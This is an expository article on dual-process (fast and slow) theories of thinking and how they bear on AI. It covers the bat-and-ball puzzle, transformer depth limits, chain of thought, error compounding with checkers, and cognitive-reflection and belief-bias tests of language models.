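# Fast and slow reasoning in AI: pairing a general pattern-matching model with a specialised reasoner

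## Fast and slow thinking, in people and in neural networks

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind that draws on learned associations and a slow, effortful kind that works through a problem in steps. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the distinction, usually calling the two kinds System 1 and System 2. They use it to describe where neural networks go wrong and to design systems that pair a general pattern-matching model with a specialised reasoner. The standard illustration from psychology is a small arithmetic puzzle.

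### The bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1.00 dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think at once of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 1.10 and the pair 1.20. Write x for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, so:

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The algebra is easy, yet 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Kahneman (2002) reported these figures, which came from the decision researcher Shane Frederick, in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined the puzzle with two similar ones and gave the three-question test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none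 right, and 17% got all three.

Frederick had several reasons for thinking that "10 cents" comes to mind first and that people must suppress it to answer correctly. Most wrong answers are 10 cents. People who ended with 5 cents had often written 10 and crossed it out, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had felt drawn to the wrong answer themselves. People also do much better on a problem with the same structure in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. They have to calculate the answer (the bagel costs 12 cents) because 37 doesn't split as easily as 1.10.

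Kahneman attributed the errors to lax monitoring. The fast process produces an answer and the slow process is supposed to check it, but people are usually content to accept a plausible one.

### From two systems to two types of process

The modern theory began with a different puzzle. Four cards on a table show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must one turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other"? The answer is A and 7, since only an A paired with some other number breaks the rule. About 10% of people choose those two. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, which are the cards the rule mentions. In the mid-1970s, the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people who had only matched cards to the words in the rule then justified their choice by the logic of the task. One mental process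 seemed to make the choice and another to supply the reasons.

*The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) described the two sides in computational terms. The associative system works by similarity and by what has occurred close together in time, while the rule-based system operates on symbols with logical content and variables, as the algebra above does. Both systems can run at once and reach different answers. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) introduced them to general readers.

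By then Stanovich himself had given up the labels "System 1" and "System 2". Evans and Stanovich (2013) object in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that "System 1" suggests a single thing in the brain, when it covers emotional reactions, innate modules, and habits practised until they are automatic. They prefer the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes, and they separate the properties that define each type from those that usually accompany it.

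| | Type 1 (fast process) | Type 2 (slow process) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; needs no working memory | Needs working memory; can reason from suppositions |
| Typical | Fast, parallel | Slow, serial |
| Typical | Associative | Rule-based |
| Typical | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Typical | Biased answers | Correct answers |

Working memory holds the few items a person keeps in mind while using them. Type 1 processes run whenever their trigger appears and don't need working memory. Type 2 processes depend on it because the person has to keep a supposition ("say the ball costs 10 cents") separate from what they actually believe while working out its consequences.

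Speed and error are typical of the fast process but don't define it, although popular accounts put them first. Someone who applies a rule hastily and carelessly is still doing Type 2 thinking. The fast process does well in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, where practice has made many of the cues familiar and nobody arranges them to mislead. It does badly in a hostile environment, of which the bat-and-ball problem is a small example.

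Theorists also disagree about how the two types of thinking interact. In Sloman's account, they run in parallel and compete. In Kahneman's account, and in Evans and Stanovich's, the fast process produces a default answer and the slow one may then intervene. Designers of two-part AI systems face the same choice, and the second arrangement needs a way to decide when the slow component should intervene.

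### Objections from psychology, and the replies

The lists of paired features used to distinguish fast from slow thinking grew longer with each new theory, and Evans (2008) noted that authors described these features consistently. That consistency encouraged the belief that the features always occur together. Keren and Schul (2009) objected that they do not, and that many vary by degree. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, pointed out that six either-or features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which a strict two-system theory permits only two.

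Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist ever predicted such a perfect alignment, and that a single necessary and sufficient property can separate the two types. Differences of degree belong within Type 2, where people think more or less carefully. This seems right, but if speed and accuracy are only correlates, timing an answer or checking whether it is right can't show which process produced it. An experimenter has to interfere with one process and see what happens to the other.

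Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also make the more radical claim that intuition and deliberation both apply rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgement", and sometimes the same rules. Even visual illusions fit this account, since a dot shaded at the top looks hollow and one shaded at the bottom looks raised, as if the visual system applied a rule that light comes from above. People follow the rule of betting on the name they recognise without thinking, but an investor can also adopt it as a deliberate strategy. In one study, this rule predicted the 128 men's singles matches at Wimbledon as well as or better than the official rankings. On this view, deliberation is not generally more accurate than intuition, because a rule's success depends on how well it suits the environment.

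The reply is that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so shared rules do not imply a shared mechanism. Evans and Stanovich base their case on experiments that try to separate the two processes. In one, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the arguments vary independently in whether they are valid and whether their conclusions are believable. When the argument was invalid, 71% still accepted the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but only 10% accepted the unbelievable one that some millionaires are not rich. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Both logic and belief therefore affect people's answers, but belief has more influence and logic less when people are under time pressure or holding something else in memory. This is an increase in one specific bias, whereas a load that merely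 made the task harder would be expected to produce more guessing.

That evidence is good but not decisive, since a defender of a single process can say that people under cognitive load fall back on whichever rules are easiest to apply. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on the article, argues that a fast default with optional intervention looks much like the single process that Evans and Stanovich reject. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, had already criticised Sloman's version as too loosely specified and asked for explicit models of both processes. Neural networks at least provide such models, since an experimenter can inspect their internals and remove parts.

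The psychologist Wim De Neys has challenged the division of labour between fast intuition and slow logic. Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, describes four experiments that De Neys ran with Bence Bago. One problem describes a group of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and asks whether a strong member of the group is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. Participants had to answer at once, in one experiment within three seconds and in another while also memorising a grid pattern. They could then reconsider for as long as they liked. About half the time, both answers were wrong. Participants corrected a wrong first answer in about 10% of cases, but in about 30% their first answer was already right, so roughly three in four of the correct final answers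 had been right from the start.

Three seconds and a grid may still leave room for a little deliberation. Lucky guessing is a less likely explanation, because people responded differently to control problems in which stereotype and numbers agreed. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used the same two-answer method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem and again questioned the idea that sound reasoning needs slow correction. They propose a hybrid model in which several intuitions, some of them logical, compete. If one clearly dominates, the person is confident and moves on, but a close contest lowers confidence and makes deliberation more likely.

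De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the assumption of "exclusivity", the belief that only one of the two processes can produce certain responses. He also discusses the problem of the switch, or how a reasoner shifts from intuition to deliberation. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, reply that research on how people work out what others think offers abundant evidence for exclusivity, so whether it holds may well depend on the task.

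Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, report that telling people to stop and think yields only weak gains, and that even large payments for correct answers do not help much. In their meta-analysis, longer thinking mostly helped people who were less biased to begin with and did little for the most biased. This evidence is about people, but it is a useful warning for anyone hoping to improve a machine by giving it more time.

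### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training uses an enormous body of writing to adjust the weights so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability.

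To produce text, a program first cuts the input into tokens, which are short words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass up through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer the list at every position takes in information from earlier positions and then undergoes further arithmetic. At the top, the list at the last position yields a probability for each token in the vocabulary:

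P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run through the layers, from bottom to top, is called a forward pass. A pass goes through the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, so a model that must answer the bat-and-ball problem with only a number has to do all the arithmetic in the few passes that produce the answer.

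A chain of thought relaxes that limit. The model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input to later passes. Once the model has written "2x = 0.10", the next pass can start from that equation at the first layer. The text serves as a kind of working memory. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes a similar idea about people. The parallel is loose, because a single forward pass can also carry intermediate results in its internal numbers. The written steps also need not be what produced the answer, as Wason and Evans's card experiment showed for the reasons people gave for their choices.

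Users first obtained chains of thought by asking for them or by putting worked examples in the prompt. A reasoning model produces them without being asked. Developers typically make one by applying reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to a trained language model. The model writes many chains for problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more probable. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of such models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the chains of o1 and its successor o3 contain characteristic phrases, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where the model checks a step.

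### Three things called System 2

Writers on AI apply the psychologists' labels in different ways. Li and colleagues class ordinary language models as System 1 and reasoning models as System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls language models in general "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. His System 1 is a network that makes a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few forward passes. This takes 10 to 70 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds.

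Each usage relies on a different row of the table above. Roitman separates fast from slow by speed and serial operation, which are only typical features. Li and colleagues use step-by-step analysis, which is closer to the defining feature. A model that immediately answers "10 cents" has written no intermediate steps it could reread, even if the answer took three tokens. For AI, it is more useful to define the fast process as answering without intermediate steps and the slow process as any extra computation before answering. That extra computation can come from three different sources.

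Slow thinking in a neural network may come from running the same network for longer, as in a chain of thought. The same weights produce both the quick and the slow answer, and the only additions are time and a place to write intermediate steps.

Slow thinking may come from a second trained network. Li and colleagues describe process reward models, networks trained to score each step in a chain of reasoning so that errors can be detected before the chain ends. Roitman describes cascades in which a small, fast model handles the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a slower language model. The rule that decides which cases to pass on is called a gate. The second network can have different weaknesses from the first, but it has also learned from examples and can be wrong.

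An exact program outside any neural network can also do the reasoning. A solver derives an answer from a formal statement of the problem, and a checker tests whether a proposed answer obeys the rules. Logic programming languages such as Prolog, which dates from the 1970s, do this kind of work, and Li and colleagues count symbolic logic among the early System 2 technologies. Given the two equations of the bat-and-ball problem, a correct solver returns 0.05 for the ball every time. But it depends on the equations being written correctly. If a language model translates "costs 1.00 more" as "costs 1.00", the solver will receive bat + ball = 1.10 and bat = 1.00, and will correctly derive 0.10 from those equations.

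Evidence about one of these arrangements does not apply to the others. If an experiment shows that longer chains of thought raise a model's score, that is little evidence about whether a second network would have helped, and no evidence about the value of an exact solver.

### What reliability means

A score on one set of questions is a poor measure of reliability. A reliable system is consistently right, even when someone rewords the question, changes the numbers or makes the problem harder. A student who has memorised "5 cents" will pass the bat-and-ball test but fail the banana-and-bagel version, because the prices are different.

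Reliability also includes knowing when an answer is doubtful. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

P(answer is correct | confidence is p) = p

A well-calibrated reasoner is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. People often fall short of this. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt sure of a first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence had no relation to accuracy. Language models have a similar fault, at least when they state their confidence in words. Roitman describes these statements as notoriously poorly calibrated. The fault does more harm in a two-part system that calls the slow process only when the fast one is unsure, because the slow process never checks a confident wrong answer, such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

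## Theory: why a reasoner might need to be separate

Designers of AI systems have four main reasons for adding a slow process. A single forward pass can do only a limited amount of work in sequence. Small errors accumulate over a long series of steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. And a network that learns from examples may not learn a rule that holds for every case. These reasons alone don't show that the slow process should be separate from the network.

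### A forward pass has a fixed depth

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone calls out a list of moves, such as "swap the first two" or "put the last cup at the front". To work out where each cup ends up, a person would follow the moves one at a time. Several people could share the work by combining moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, moves 3 and 4 into another, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 32 moves take 5 rounds and 1,024 moves take 10. The number of rounds grows with the list, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers.

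Theorists make this precise by treating a forward pass as a circuit of logic gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether most inputs are true). A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this.

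*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the expressive power a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of the cups |
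| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, likewise reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows why writing steps down helps. In T steps, a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates. At each step it looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next one and writes the result as a token, so the following gate gets a new pass through all the layers. A very short chain adds little, because a wide circuit could try every possible chain at once. With two possible tokens and ten steps, there are only 1,024 chains.

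Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem. The models solved it with intermediate steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. To test whether the steps helped simply by giving the models more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These models did much worse, so the benefit came mainly from being able to reuse the results.

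In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked what a trained model can still do when its chain of thought is deleted. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach, and prove that no transformer can beat it if its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain, such as filler tokens. Extra time alone is not enough, because the tokens have to carry results forward. On a variant of the cup problem with 60 possible outcomes, small transformers solved lists of 8 to 128 moves with a chain but fell to chance without it. Models trained to answer directly could handle only short lists, though deeper models handled longer ones.

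The same researchers found that deleting the chains of open reasoning models lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the sentences in a chain didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain. This is weaker evidence than the results on lists of moves, since nobody knows the ceiling for these problems. A finished chain also often states the answer, so deleting it removes more than the reasoning.

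None of this requires a second component, because the same network can in principle do whatever an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time if it runs for longer. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues that neural networks match System 1, that symbolic programs match System 2, and that intelligence needs both. The circuit results support only the weaker conclusion that hard serial problems need extra steps and somewhere to write them down.

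There is still a practical case for a separate program. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs show that, under idealised assumptions about the network, suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also note that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times would probably take too much computation in practice. A few lines of ordinary code can follow a million moves of the cups in about a second without error, whereas a network that writes out a million steps could make a mistake at any of them.

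### Errors accumulate

Suppose that a task takes n steps and every step has to be right. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then:

P(all n steps right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A reasoner that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting 100 steps in a row right, so it fails at nearly two out of three such tasks. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this calculation in talks to argue that systems that write one token at a time cannot be reliable over long answers.

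Now add a checker that catches a proportion c of the wrong steps and makes the reasoner try again. Assume for the moment that it never rejects a right step. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- The step is right and the checker accepts it, with probability 1 − e.
- The step is wrong and the checker misses the mistake, with probability e(1 − c).
- The step is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability ec.

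The reasoner repeats the step until the checker accepts it. The probability that an accepted step is wrong is therefore:

e′ = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

If the checker catches 90% of mistakes, e′ is 0.001 / 0.991, or about 0.00101. The chance of success over 100 steps rises to (1 − 0.00101)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and the reasoner needs only about 101 attempts to complete them. The table shows how success depends on the checker when the reasoner's own error rate stays at 1%.

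| Wrong steps caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A checker that catches nine mistakes in ten lets the reasoner go about ten times as far with the same chance of success.

Random false alarms make little difference to this result. If the checker also rejected 10% of correct steps, success over 100 steps would fall from 0.90 to 0.89, and the reasoner would need about 112 attempts. A checker that rejects the same correct step every time is worse, because the reasoner can get past that point only by making a mistake that the checker misses.

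The assumption of independent errors matters much more. A network that misreads a question while solving it may well misread it again while checking. If it cannot detect half of its mistakes, c cannot exceed 50%, and success over 100 steps cannot exceed 0.60, however carefully it checks. Retrying also helps only if the next attempt can give a different result. The best reason for making the checker separate is that a checker with different weaknesses could catch some of the mistakes the network misses. But even an exact program can work from a misread question if it relies on the network's translation.

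A defender of the single network could reply that the original formula treats every mistake as final, whereas reasoning models often go back over a step and correct it. A model that caught 90% of its own mistakes would reach the same 0.90 without a partner. The calculation therefore supports checking, but it supports a separate checker only where that checker catches mistakes the network would miss.

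Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent operations. Compounding error, limited depth, or a shortage of long problems in the training data would each produce that pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show which is responsible.

### Checking can be easier than finding

The standard example is 3-SAT, a problem with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition. Checking proposed values for 100 variables takes one pass through the list. Finding them by trying every combination could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰.

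P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP, which includes 3-SAT, is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, so nobody can say for certain that a computer can't solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Many theorists used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. AI systems refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, and a computer can check a version of the proof written in the formal language Lean. OpenAI had announced its own refutation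 a day earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the running time of OpenAI's algorithm at roughly exp(n/√log n) (Aaronson, 2026).

This still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so every known method of finding a solution remains much slower than checking one. The new algorithms also make no difference to problems of realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

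The gap suggests a way to divide the work between a network and a checker. Suppose that each of the network's proposals is right with probability p, and that an exact checker tests them all. The chance that at least one of k independent proposals is right is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A network that is right only 5% of the time would succeed 92% of the time with 50 tries. Random guessing among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would almost never succeed, so the network's proposals have to be right often enough for repeated tries to work. Subbarao Kambhampati's proposal for planning divides the work this way, with a language model suggesting plans and exact programs testing them.

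But complexity theory compares the best possible methods on the hardest cases, so a gap there between checking and solving doesn't show that neural networks are better at checking. A network may use a poor method for both. Most people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem could easily check their answer, but they don't. A program that checks every answer would remove this particular failure.

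Such a program needs an exact statement of what counts as right, which exists for a 3-SAT problem but not for a request for good advice. Some negative answers are also hard to check. If a system reports that no values meet all the conditions, it can't prove this with one example, and no known form of proof is short for every such case. The argument is therefore strong for tasks with a fast exact test and weak for other tasks.

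### Rules that hold for every case

Riedmiller imagines an AI assistant that correctly adds 13 and 5 but gives 66 as the sum of 6 and 58. It has learned something close to addition that works on small numbers. It lacks systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a rule to every case it covers, including cases unlike those in training. An ordinary addition program has this ability by design, because its rule for carrying a digit uses variables that can stand for any digits.

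The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose work Riedmiller draws on, calls systems without this ability brittle. He argues for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Ron Sun, who has built two-process models of the mind since the 1990s, defends a similar view. His *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024) compares language models to human intuition, since both work by association and similarity and learn statistical patterns from a great deal of experience. People can also follow rules rigorously, which Sun thinks requires a separate, symbolic process.

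Sun concedes that scaling up language models might eventually give them full symbolic ability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition, but they later did so through raw computing power. Even if language models did acquire full symbolic ability, Sun would keep a separate symbolic part because people could inspect and control it more easily, and because the system could then change how it reasons without extensive retraining.

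Much of Sun's evidence about what language models cannot do comes from 2021 to 2023. Since then, a model has discovered a new algorithm for 3-SAT, which is hard to explain by intuition alone. Sun's point about inspection holds up better. People have good reason to trust that algorithm partly because Lean, an exact program, can check the proof.

Other researchers want distinct components but would build them from neural networks. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, credit Yoshua Bengio with the idea that System 2 corresponds to symbolic processing. But the 2019 talk they cite is titled *From system 1 deep learning to system 2 deep learning*, which suggests that he meant to extend neural networks. Bengio and Anirudh Goyal later proposed dividing a network into specialised modules that share information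 through a narrow channel, so that the system can reuse familiar modules in new combinations.

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, also proposes a system with several trained parts, including a world model that predicts what will happen after an action. The system has a fast mode, in which it reacts directly to what it perceives, and a slow mode, in which it uses the world model to search for a series of actions whose predicted results meet its objectives well. Bengio, Goyal and LeCun therefore support separation, but their proposals don't offer the exact guarantees that a symbolic program can give.

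A separate reasoner may not help if the network decides the final answer. In November 2023, ChatGPT with a plug-in for exact mathematics correctly told Gronchi and Perini that the digit 9 appears 20 times in the numbers from 1 to 100. When they replied that the right number was 19, it agreed. More basically, they ask whether the symbolic process is necessary at all if a network can solve structured problems such as mathematics and chess on its own.

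Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that one system can produce both kinds of thinking. They model a person as a network that completes patterns, much as a language model does. Intuition is a short completion and deliberation is a long one. The bat-and-ball problem makes "10 cents" a likely continuation, but it also brings to mind the equation "bat = ball + 1 dollar". As in De Neys's model of competing intuitions, the person is unsure when the two are about equally strong. Deliberation is a habit, learned from other people, of working through steps until one answer is clearly stronger.

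This account also explains why people in experiments reason less well while memorising something. Rehearsing the digits or patterns keeps interrupting a long completion, but a short one can finish without interruption. Practice can shorten the process. A student who has applied the same logical rule hundreds of times may see the conclusion at once, because the sequence has become part of the network's weights.

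Leibo and colleagues show that fast and slow behaviour can come from one reasoner, but they don't show that one network is enough for reliable reasoning. Their model also has a separate memory, which the network uses when it deliberates. Deliberation is a learned habit, and it can fail to start. If the network puts 95% of its probability on "10 cents", there is little conflict between answers to trigger further thought, so a confident mistake gets past this slow process as easily as it gets past a gate.

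### What experiments could show

If depth is the obstacle, a model that answers directly should fail once a problem has too many dependent steps, and adding layers should let it handle more steps. The experiments with lists of moves already show this, but they don't test whether the slow process should be separate. To show that it should, an experimenter would have to give a single network as much extra computation as the two-part system uses and find that it still does worse.

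If errors compound, a graph of the logarithm of the success rate against the number of steps should be a straight line, because taking logarithms of the formula gives log P = n log(1 − e). A checker should make the line less steep. An experiment could compare checks by the same network, by a different network and by an exact program, with the same number of retries for each. If the network's own checks flatten the line as much as the others do, a separate checker adds nothing.

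Researchers can test whether checking solutions is easier for neural networks than finding them by asking a model to solve a set of problems and then to judge proposed solutions to the same problems. If half of the proposed solutions are correct, guessing would get half of the judgements right, so the comparison has to allow for this. Exact checkers should help most where the network produces some correct answers but can't distinguish them from its wrong ones.

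To test systematic generalisation, researchers can train a system on short or familiar problems and then test it on longer or reworded ones. A system with an exact solver should stay accurate as long as the network translates each problem correctly. If deliberation is a learned habit, accuracy should instead depend on how familiar the individual steps are, and practice should turn slow correct answers into fast ones.

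An experimenter can also damage part of a system and see which abilities it loses. If the reasoner is a separate component, it should be possible to disable it and leave quick answers intact. Damage to a single system would be more likely to impair both reasoning and quick answers. However, losing only the reasoning would not rule out the learned-habit view, since training could store a habit in its own region of one network.

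## Behavioural tests: do language models show two kinds of thinking?

Psychologists study fast and slow thinking with tasks on which the two tend to give different answers. Researchers can give a language model the same tasks and see which answer it produces. Psychologists also use time limits and memory loads to restrict slow thinking. Researchers can similarly tell a model to reply with only the answer, which removes its written steps, or to work through the problem, which adds them. Many newer models have a setting for this. If a model often makes the intuitive error without written steps and rarely makes it with them, it behaves as dual-process theory would predict.

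### Cognitive reflection tests

A good test item has a wrong answer that comes to mind first and a single right answer that reflection can reach. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) adds that it must differ substantially from published items, since a model may have read that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022; final version 2023) used 150 new problems to avoid this. Fifty had the structure of the bat-and-ball problem. Another fifty were like this one: if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets? The answer is 7 hours, though 4 comes to mind. The other fifty described something that doubles every day. If a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave after 60 days, it half fills the cave after 59 days, not 30.

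The researchers gave the problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and compared them with 455 people.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

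The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. Larger ones processed the problems well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, and GPT-3 did so more often than people. The ChatGPT models did better and usually wrote out their steps unprompted. Writing out steps may not fully explain their success, because GPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems when the researchers allowed only a short answer, and the same restriction made no significant difference to GPT-3.5's performance.

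Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these models had well-developed intuitions, and another of their experiments shows how a model could acquire one. They put solved examples in front of each problem and gave it to GPT-3. On the tailoring type, accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. On the bat-and-ball type, it rose from zero to about 78% after 30. Every problem of that type has the same solution:

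cheaper item = (total − difference) / 2

A model that has learned this formula needs one subtraction and one halving, which a fixed-depth network can easily do in a forward pass. A correct direct answer may therefore come from a real calculation, a shortcut that works only for this type of problem, or a remembered solution.

The same study included 50 questions with a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" GPT-3 went along with the false assumption 72% of the time and people 64%, while GPT-4 corrected it 88% of the time, mostly without writing any steps first. These questions don't share a formula, so shortcuts for one type of arithmetic problem can't explain that improvement, although broader training might.

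### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

Researchers can test whether a model is reasoning or remembering a solution by changing a famous puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to solve.

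| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. To test for memorisation, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

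This is good evidence that high scores on well-known puzzles can come from memory. It doesn't show that the models can't reason, because the researchers kept the thinking setting off and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Results also varied between models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped looking for a trick in most of the altered riddles.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

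Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Consider this syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

All flowers need water.

Roses need water.

Therefore roses are flowers.

Each sentence is true, but the argument is invalid, because flowers and roses could both need water without roses being flowers. The mistake is obvious in another argument with the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. Someone who accepts the first argument but rejects the second is judging the conclusions, since the logic is the same in both.

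In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written syllogisms. People and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. Their main error was also the same, as both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The models were more confident on the problems that people answered quickly, even after the researchers controlled for problem type and whether the answer was right.

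The resemblance was weaker on Wason's card task, where the larger models did better than people and made different mistakes. People again tended to match cards to the rule, while the models more often picked a card the rule didn't apply to. Both groups did better when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, than when it was arbitrary. Among people, only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. A chain of thought similarly helped a strong model, which became fairly accurate even on arbitrary and nonsense rules, particularly when the prompt included worked examples of the right kind of reasoning.

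Newer models have largely overcome belief bias on simple syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments and measured bias as:

accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

The table gives some of their results. The last row shows the results for an imaginary model that calls every argument invalid, calculated from the make-up of their test set.

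| Model | Agree | Conflict | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
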